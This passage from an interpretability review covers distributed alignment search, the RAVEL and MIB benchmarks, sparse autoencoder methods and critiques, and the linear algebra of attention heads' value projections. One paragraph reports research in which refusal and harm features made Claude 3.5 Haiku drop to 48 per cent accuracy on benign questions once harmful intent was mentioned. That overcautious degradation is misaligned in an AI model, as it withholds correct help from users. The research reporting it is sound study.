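|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components chosen with a linear classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Subspace from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Subspace from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Making no intervention would score 50. The adversarial probe, which looks for the subspace whose removal most impairs a linear classifier's prediction of the attribute, scored about the same. So did sparse autoencoders, at 48.6 and 46.8. Subspaces that predicted the attribute well were therefore poor for controlling it. Multi-task DAS did best, but scored only 10 to 16 points above the no-intervention baseline.

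Some attributes were much easier to separate than others. Multi-task DAS could change language without changing continent, but it could not cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. These pairs were also hard to separate with the other supervised methods, five in all. Because the methods have different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from the model and not from one method's weaknesses.

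Separation also improved with depth. The Iso score for the country subspace rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The attributes of "Paris" may therefore be less well separated for a head in an early layer than for one in the middle of the network.

### The same test on newer models

Mueller and colleagues included the country, continent and language of cities in their 2025 benchmark, MIB, and tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute, so the score without any intervention is again about 50%. The table gives the average accuracy over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

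| Model | Target | Whole hidden state | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 48 (62) | 75 (85) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 49 (57) | 57 (67) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 45 (56) | 62 (70) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 53 (62) | 75 (83) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 47 (53) | 58 (64) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 47 (57) | 63 (70) |

Replacing the whole hidden state fails, as in the worked example, because it carries over every attribute of the source city. In late layers, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt also already contains the model's answer, so a source prompt about the language of Tokyo can make the model answer "Japanese" to a question about the country of Paris. Scores above 50 do not always indicate that attributes have been separated, since two cities may share a continent or a language. Mueller and colleagues reduce such accidental successes by using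 Wikipedia sentences as sources, and scores on those were generally lower.

The continent results are good evidence for a separable subspace. The country results are much weaker, at best 17 points above doing nothing. A learned rotation was not always necessary, since selecting individual coordinates of the hidden state scored 80 for continent in Llama, compared with 83 for DAS.

These subspaces are too large for a single attention head to pass on whole, because one head's value vector has only 128 numbers. MIB gave DAS an eighth of the hidden dimensions, which is 512 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues reported high scores for multi-task DAS with about 4 per cent, or roughly 164 dimensions. But the researchers chose these sizes, and an attribute may need far fewer dimensions. Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

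### Why overlap limits a swap

DAS cannot fully isolate a feature whose direction overlaps with another's. To replace only country, QQᵀ would have to leave the country direction unchanged and map the language direction to zero. Because QQᵀ is an orthogonal projection, it can do both only if the two directions are perpendicular.

In the earlier example, country lies along (1, 0) and language along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose source and base differ by one unit in each attribute. Their difference along (1, 0) is then 1.6, so a swap along that direction changes the country by 1.6 units instead of 1. A swap along the probe direction, rescaled to (0.8, −0.6), changes the country by 1 unit but also changes the language by −0.6. No choice of direction avoids both errors. The model may still answer correctly, since it only has to rank the correct token first and small errors often don't change the ranking.

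Separating attributes is easier for a value projection because it doesn't write its result back into the same hidden state. It can read along (0.8, −0.6) and get the country without picking up the language. So weak scores for country and language on RAVEL and MIB don't show that an attention head couldn't separate them.

### Can a swap succeed by the wrong route?

Even a swap that changes the answer as intended may not reveal how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a toy network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

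hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3 = x

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes the first two numbers, changes the base's hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the third number did not change. The match occurs because the swap uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which then affects the output.

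Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Swapping the activation only along a direction that DAS found inside an MLP layer moved the model towards the wrong name, but swapping the layer's entire activation did not.

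In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind DAS, object to the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They first argue that the test for an illusion also flags a correct direction. The test removes the part of a direction that the next matrix sends to zero and checks whether the swap still works. When they apply it to (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the correct direction in the toy network, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5.

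This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it depends on leaving the trimmed vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, but the dormant direction then also passes the test, because trimming and rescaling turn both directions into the same vector. The toy network is too small to show whether the test can tell a genuine direction from a dormant one.

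Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. A swap in the MLP activations produced the intended name in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for a swap in the residual stream at the same layer. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the gap between the scores of the two names, which can halve without changing the answer, for example if the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which the direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair.

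The problem remains mathematically possible, but the dispute casts doubt on how large it is in practice. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking more than the final answer. RAVEL and MIB both make their city swaps in the residual stream. The values of one attention head are not a bottleneck, because other heads can carry the same information, so a successful swap there would need additional checks.

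### Features that need a plane

The second of the four claims allows for a small subspace, and some features do seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues define when they do. A multidimensional feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for the first case and a dog's breed for the second. A circle doesn't split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, x² + y² = 1 under every rotation, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y, and neither coordinate stays at zero while the other varies.

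Researchers have found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small. Intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to calculations with days and months, which is evidence that the models use these representations.

Engels and colleagues consider this compatible with linear storage, since a circle lies in a plane. In their revised superposition hypothesis, the hidden state is a sum of many low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A value projection then has to preserve the whole plane. If it kept only the axis that points towards Monday, it would map Tuesday and Sunday to the same point, Wednesday and Saturday to a second, and Thursday and Friday to a third.

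It is less clear that the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early or late time of day shifts the representation towards the neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, the hidden states clustered around the seven days, with the space between them empty. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

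Their experiment also gives some of the clearest evidence that one token vector holds several attributes. The hidden state at the weekday token encoded both the day and the hour, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane containing the circle of weekdays. When the model completed "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's hidden state around the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early–late difference that lay outside that plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model could read the day and the hour from the same vector with very little interference between them.

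### Storage by size instead of direction

A more serious counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a single hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks, whose hidden states had 48 or 64 numbers, stored the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction, which the paper compares to the layers of an onion.

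A simplified version with two tokens, a and b, shows why no linear read-out works. Let a lie along (1, 0) and b along (0, 1), and write the first token at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1. The four possible sequences are:

| Sequence | Hidden state | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| bb | (0, 1.1) | b |
| ba | (0.1, 1) | a |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | b |
| aa | (1.1, 0) | a |

All four points lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates along it, so no threshold on a linear score can separate a from b. A nonlinear procedure can separate them by identifying the first token from the larger coordinate, subtracting it, and reading the second token from what remains.

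It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. These were recurrent networks trained on a simple task, and the larger ones, with 128 or more hidden numbers, learned to store each position in its own linear subspace. However, Mueller and colleagues mention onion-like storage as one possible explanation for a failure in MIB, where DAS found at best faint signs of a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. The models may equally well have no such variable. If a transformer did use onion-like storage, a value projection could not select one attribute, because the attributes would all share the same directions and would have to be kept or discarded together.

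## Can sparse autoencoders find the features unaided?

Distributed alignment search finds a subspace only for an attribute that a researcher has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on a model's hidden states without labels. It is a wide network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. If hidden states are sparse sums of feature directions, the trained dictionary should contain those directions, and one could then check which of them a head's value projection keeps.

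### Encoder, dictionary and loss

An SAE handles each hidden state h in two steps:

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).
2. The decoder multiplies each number in z by its dictionary direction and adds up the results: ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

Each entry of z is called a latent. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature, and most of the debate about SAEs is over how often it does.

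Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, train the encoder and decoder together to minimise this loss, averaged over tokens:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z_1|d_1| + z_2|d_2| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that grows with the total activity of the latents. It includes the lengths |d_j| because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing ĥ, by halving every z_j and doubling every d_j.

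Raising the constant λ leaves fewer latents active, but it makes the reconstruction worse and shrinks the latents that stay active. If a hidden state contains one feature with strength 2 along a direction of length 1, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation. This loss is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 1.9 instead of 2, and a feature weaker than 0.1 doesn't activate its latent.

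Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents for each token. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero.

### Why sparsity might undo superposition

If three features are stored in a plane along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and only one is active at a time, a dictionary of these three directions can reconstruct every hidden state with a single latent. A feature of strength 1 then adds 1 to the L1 penalty. The four axis directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), also reconstruct every hidden state without error, but the second and third features each need two latents and add 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 to the penalty. We can't tell the two dictionaries apart by reconstruction error alone,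 but the true one has a lower average L1 penalty.

The argument weakens when features are active together. If the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, then h = (1.5, 0.87). An encoder that takes the dot product of h with each feature direction gets 1.5, 0 and −1.5. After the ReLU, only the first latent is active, so the encoder misses the second feature. The recovery procedure from compressed sensing would find the strengths 2 and 1 exactly, but an SAE uses a less accurate encoder that takes little enough compute to run on billions of tokens.

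Extreme sparsity is also a poor target. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE could store every hidden state as its own dictionary entry. It would reconstruct each state perfectly with one active latent, without explaining what the state represents.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the hidden states.

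Many of the latents had clear meanings. One was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others on neuroscience, tourist attractions, sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. To check a proposed meaning, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well that meaning matched the text that activated the latent. They also changed the latent's strength and looked for a matching change in the studied model's output.

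About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues also describe their collection of features as incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for testing whether it captures the model's computations faithfully.

### Changing the country of "Paris" with latents

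RAVEL is a harder test for SAEs, because editing their latents has to change one attribute without changing the others. Karvonen and colleagues used it as one of eight measures to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They encode the hidden states of, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and put it back into the residual stream. The disentanglement score is again the average of Cause and Iso, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5.

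The SAE is trained without labels, but it is not quite unaided here because SAEBench uses labels to choose which latents stand for country. It trains an on/off mask over the latents with 7,000 labelled examples, divided equally between Cause and Iso. Huang and colleagues had chosen latents with a linear probe, and their SAEs scored slightly below the no-intervention baseline. The higher scores in SAEBench may therefore come partly from better selection of latents rather than better dictionaries.

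Karvonen and colleagues set an upper reference of 0.87 by training a rotation of the hidden state together with a mask, a supervised method related to distributed alignment search. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token. The SAEs scored 0.72 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, roughly 60 per cent of the way from the score for doing nothing to the supervised score. They scored only 0.51 at layer 19 of the same model and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The later Gemma layer may be an unfair test, because by then the model has often moved the information it needs from the entity to the last token of the prompt.

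SAEs usually have between 20 and 200 active latents per token, but Karvonen and colleagues got their best RAVEL scores with more than 400. Although sparsity is meant to separate features, they suspect that a strict limit on active latents forces the SAE to merge several concepts into one latent.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. A latent for France might split into separate latents for French politics, French food and French football. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and the interpretability of single latents generally improved, but most autoencoder designs became worse at isolating concepts. In one test, the researchers removed a concept by setting a fixed number of latents to zero. Wider dictionaries did worse, even after accounting for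 the number of latents removed. The researchers think splitting is the likely cause.

Feature absorption affects concepts when one implies another. Suppose Europe and France have perpendicular directions of length 1, and "Paris" contains both at strength 1. With a separate latent for each direction, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the France latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it alone can reconstruct "Paris" at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. But the Europe latent then no longer activates on "Paris", so the dictionary doesn't show that the model still represents Paris as European.

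Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with spelling, where the right answer is known for every token. They train a linear probe for each first letter, find the latents that best detect that letter, and calculate how much of the probe's signal comes from other latents. A "starts with S" latent might fail to activate on an arbitrary 5 per cent of the tokens that start with S. Absorption increased with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features in nested dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs also did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity, although their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of the leading designs.

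### Different seeds and missing variance

Training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. This is consistent with theory, since several dictionaries can fit the same data about equally well unless the data meet fairly strong conditions.

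Korznikov and colleagues also found that most dictionary directions in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to their random starting points after 5 per cent of the training steps. By then, the SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end. Much of the improvement therefore came without large changes in direction, which may help explain why the starting point influences the final dictionary.

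SAEs leave part of the hidden state unexplained whatever the seed, and the missing part can matter more than its size suggests. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and applies to the SAEs of that time.

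A common measure, "loss recovered", makes such damage look small because it compares it with the damage from replacing the hidden state with zeros. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.5 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0) = 95 per cent of the loss, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is severe for a good language model.

### Tests with known features

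Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, so that they could compare SAE dictionaries with the true features. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct target of 20 active latents.

When all features were equally frequent, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the feature directions. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9 per cent, so the data contained enough information to recover them, and the other designs had learned a different way to reconstruct the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK found 43 per cent and the rest found between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four designs still explained about 71 per cent of the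 variance.

The artificial space was more crowded than a language model's is likely to be. By the √(k/d) estimate, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce interference of about 0.45 of a true signal, while 160 active features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would produce 0.26. The artificial features were also independent, unlike real ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many features SAEs miss in language models, but it does show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well even when the directions it learns are almost completely wrong.

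### How well do random dictionaries score?

For real hidden states, Korznikov and colleagues built three controls that restrict what an SAE can learn:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) must stay at 0.8 or above.
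- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the thresholds and the dictionary directions learn.

The table shows BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token. The probing column gives the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant latent. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | RAVEL |
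|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a separate test, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the trained SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

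No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The gaps were often small, partly because the dictionaries are large. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance, and both probing and RAVEL use labels to pick out the useful ones.

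Two of the controls, both versions of the frozen decoder, are also only partly random, because their encoders are trained. The description and probing tests depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for those tests. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had descriptions that predicted activity more than 70 per cent of the time. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained from raw coordinates of the same layer.

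The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also move far from their random starts. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. With the directions completely frozen, it was about 0.55, little better than doing nothing. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for changing one attribute at a time, at least at this layer, but they need not lie close to the true features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

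### Causal tests and practical uses

The best evidence that a particular latent is meaningful is an experiment on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe one that involves attention heads directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to trace the drop to features for harm and refusal that together reduced some heads' attention to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

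That is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but it does not validate the other entries in the dictionary. It also does not show what the heads' value projections separate, because the feature acts through queries and keys. Latents also differ in how much they can affect the model's behaviour. A May post by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

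SAEs can be useful without a complete or unique dictionary. Someone looking for the cause of a strange answer needs only one latent that suggests the right experiment. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* described the outputs of SAEs and similar tools as informative but hard to read, and presented a method that translates hidden states into text. Anthropic's researchers still called SAEs "a valuable tool" in June 2026, when they introduced a version that works on whole turns of a conversation.

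The larger aim of breaking a whole network into interpretable parts has lost priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

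Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly, without such a decomposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activity were counted separately. If this result holds, the directions along which MLP neurons write to the residual stream could serve as a dictionary that does not depend on an SAE's random seed, though it would omit what the embedding and attention heads write there.

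### Reading a head through a dictionary

Multiplying an SAE's reconstruction by a head's value projection divides the value vector into parts:

v = W_V b_dec + z_1 W_V d_1 + z_2 W_V d_2 + … + W_V e

Here e = h − ĥ is the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The claim that the head reads feature j whenever W_V d_j is large is only as reliable as the dictionary that supplied d_j.

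If the dictionary has split France into many latents, a head that reads one country direction may seem to read dozens of unrelated topics. With absorption, a head that reads "Europe" from every European city may seem not to read it from "Paris", because the France latent carries the signal. The last term can also matter. A head in Pythia 6.9B reads only 128 of 4,096 dimensions, so an SAE that explains 85 per cent of the overall variance could in principle miss most of what that head uses.

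To check for these problems, a researcher can repeat the analysis with a dictionary from another seed and with a frozen decoder, and can measure how much of the value vector comes from W_V e. If a head reads "country" in one dictionary but not in another, the dictionaries may be the cause, since the head's weights are the same in both analyses. Labelled attributes avoid this dependence on the dictionary, because a researcher can test whether a city's actual country is readable from a head's values.

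## What can a value projection separate in principle?

Linear algebra limits how cleanly a head's value projection can separate one feature, such as the country of "Paris", from everything else in the hidden state. These limits hold whatever a probe finds in the head's values, and they depend on the number of rows in W_V, how the feature directions are arranged, and how many features are active at once.

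### A bank of 128 read-outs

If the hidden state is a sum of m representation vectors φ, each multiplied by a strength α, W_V acts on each term separately, because it is linear:

v = W_V h = α_1 W_V φ_1 + α_2 W_V φ_2 + … + α_m W_V φ_m

Row i of the matrix, w_i, produces one number of the value vector:

v_i = w_i · h = α_1 (w_i · φ_1) + α_2 (w_i · φ_2) + … + α_m (w_i · φ_m)

Each row is therefore a probe vector, and a head in Pythia 6.9B has 128 of them. A row isolates the country feature perfectly if its dot product is 1 with the country direction and 0 with every other feature's direction.

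A linear read-out of a head's value vector v multiplies its 128 entries by weights u_1 to u_128 and adds them up. The result equals (u_1 w_1 + … + u_128 w_128) · h, where w_1 to w_128 are the rows of the value projection. The probe vectors that can be applied to h this way are therefore exactly those in the head's read subspace, which is the span of these rows.

### When is exact isolation possible?

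Let T be the span of the wanted features and U the span of the unwanted ones. To isolate the wanted features exactly, W_V must map every vector in U to zero and no nonzero vector in T to zero. T and U can therefore share only the zero vector.

If T and U meet only at zero and T has at most r dimensions, a suitable W_V exists. One way to build it is to project each wanted direction onto the space perpendicular to U and use a linearly independent set of the results as the rows.

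The kernel of a full-rank W_V has d − r dimensions, or 3,968 in Pythia 6.9B, so the unwanted features it maps to zero can span at most that many. Lowering the rank of W_V would enlarge the kernel. At rank 1, the kernel would have 4,095 dimensions, but the head would pass on only a single number.

In a three-dimensional version of the earlier example, country lies along (1, 0, 0), language along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and spelling along (0, 0, 1). As a row of W_V, the earlier probe vector, extended to (1, −0.75, 0), isolates country exactly. If we add a fourth feature, for capital cities, along (0, 0.6, 0.8), the same row also picks up −0.45 of that feature. No other row can isolate country either, because the three unwanted directions span the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

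The same argument holds in any number of dimensions. If the unwanted features span the whole space, only W_V = 0 removes them all. If the superposition hypothesis is right, this is the normal situation for a language model, since 4,096 directions in general position span a space of 4,096 dimensions. Exact readability also fails, because a perfect probe vector for the country would have to be perpendicular to every unwanted direction, and only the zero vector is.

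Feature directions need not be in general position, though. In the toy model of superposition, groups of features occupied perpendicular subspaces. A head could keep one group and drop the others without error, but it could not separate the features within that group. Correlations between features also help, since W_V has to remove only the combinations that occur in text. If two unwanted features always appear together at equal strength, only the sum of their directions has to lie in the kernel of W_V.

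### How much leaks through?

When exact isolation is impossible, the size of the error matters. We can make a simple estimate of it by assuming that the unwanted features are unit vectors in random directions and that W_V is an orthogonal projection, with perpendicular rows of length 1.

The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each of the d coordinates of a random direction contributes 1/d on average. The read subspace covers r of these coordinates, so the projection keeps an average of r/d of a random direction's squared length, or energy. In Pythia 6.9B, this is 128/4,096 = 1/32, or about 0.031.

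Suppose 50 unwanted features are active at strength 1. The dot products between random directions average to zero, so the features' energies add, and the total leaked energy in the value vector is about 50/32 ≈ 1.56. If the country direction lies entirely in the read subspace, its own energy is 1, so the value vector contains more unwanted signal than wanted signal.

But that leakage is spread over 128 dimensions, and a read-out of the country uses only one of them. The leaked energy in that dimension is 50/4,096 ≈ 0.012, and its square root is the typical error of 0.11 estimated earlier for 50 active features. So the country is easy to read from this head, even though the head is far from selective.

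The low rank of W_V does weaken the other features. Suppose spelling has a random direction, so that only 1/32 of its energy survives. A read-out of spelling has to amplify what remains, which also raises the energy of the interference to 50/128 ≈ 0.39, for a typical error of 0.62. If spelling is an on/off feature and the errors are roughly normal, a threshold at one half is right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with nearly always for the country. A probe on a head tuned to country should therefore find some spelling information even if training never favoured passing it on, so accuracy above chance for a second attribute is weak evidence of the head's function.

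Related attributes leak far more than random ones. If language overlaps with country by 0.6 and the read subspace contains the country direction, at least 0.36 of the language energy gets through, more than eleven times the share for a random feature. A head could remove language by reading along a direction perpendicular to it, such as (0.8, −0.6) in the plane of the two features. This also reduces the country signal from 1 to 0.8, so interference from everything else grows from 0.11 to 0.14 of the signal.

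### Different matrices, same head

A trained W_V need not have perpendicular rows of length 1, and the lengths of its value vectors have no fixed meaning. Take any invertible matrix Γ with r rows and r columns, replace W_V with Γ⁻¹W_V, and replace W_O with W_OΓ. The head's output doesn't change:

(W_O Γ)(Γ⁻¹ W_V) = W_O W_V

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output determines only the product of the two matrices. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that, under mild conditions, the only weight changes that preserve the output of standard attention are such changes of basis, similar ones for queries and keys, and reordering the heads. When they applied these changes to GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the outputs stayed the same to machine precision.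 Encoding word order by rotation restricts the changes allowed for queries and keys, but not those on the value side.

In the simplest case, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) multiplies a head's W_V by a positive number c and divides its W_O by c. One can also rescale a single direction. Suppose a value vector has one number for country and one for spelling, both equal to 1. If we divide the spelling row of W_V by 100 and multiply the matching column of W_O by 100, the values look almost perfectly selective for country, but the head still writes exactly the same vector to the residual stream.

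An attribute's share of the energy in the raw values depends on the basis chosen for the value space, so it cannot show whether a head is selective. The kernel, the read subspace and the accuracy of an unrestricted linear read-out don't depend on the basis. The accuracy of a probe trained with a penalty on large weights does, because the probe needs large weights to read a component that W_V has shrunk. The length of W_O W_V φ, the vector the head writes for each unit of attention, is a safer measure for comparing the strengths of two features.

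### Representation vectors and probe vectors

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear view of features into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the weighted sum assumed above. The second, linear accessibility, is that for each feature i, a fixed probe vector b_i recovers that feature's strength to within some error ε. This requires b_i · φ_i to be close to 1 and b_i · φ_j close to 0 for every other feature j, but it does not directly limit the overlap between two representation vectors, φ_i · φ_j.

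Garg and colleagues use this gap to build an extreme example. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors c_i of length 1, along with two more, p and q, that are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the rest. With one choice of the constant in their construction, the vectors for feature i are

φ_i = c_i + 3p and b_i = c_i + 3q

Any two representation vectors now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each probe vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to its own representation vector. Every read-out still works because p and q contribute almost nothing to the dot products between probes and representations.

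This arrangement makes the vectors about 3.2 times as long and raises the number of dimensions that the proof requires for a given accuracy by a factor of 256. If all the vectors instead have length 1 and the error is small, each probe vector nearly matches its own representation vector and different features are nearly perpendicular, as in the usual picture of superposition.

A row of W_V can therefore read a feature well without pointing in the feature's direction. Comparing the rows with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity could miss such a row, while multiplying W_V by the dictionary directions would not. Garg and colleagues relate the distinction between the vector that reads a feature and the feature's direction to the autoencoder's weights, since the encoder and decoder directions for the same latent often differ.

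### How many features can linear read-outs reach?

Suppose a model has m features, of which at most k are active at a time. A nonlinear decoder needs about k log(m/k) dimensions to recover them, by the compressed-sensing bound. Linear read-outs need many more. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to factors that depend on the allowed error.

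The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If every pair of features overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features can add at most k · ε/k = ε of interference to any read-out. Random vectors meet that condition once d exceeds roughly 4k² ln(m)/ε².

The proof of the lower bound has to cover every choice of representation and probe vectors, including strange ones like those above. It goes as follows:

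1. Put all the dot products b_i · φ_j in an m-by-m table. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon states that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, then any large enough group of features must contain a pair in which one feature's probe picks up more than ε/k of the other.
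3. Draw a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between each such pair. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every large group of dots contains a line must have many lines in total.
4. Some probe therefore picks up more than ε/k from at least 2k other features. At least k of these interferences have the same sign, and if those k features are active together, the error exceeds ε.

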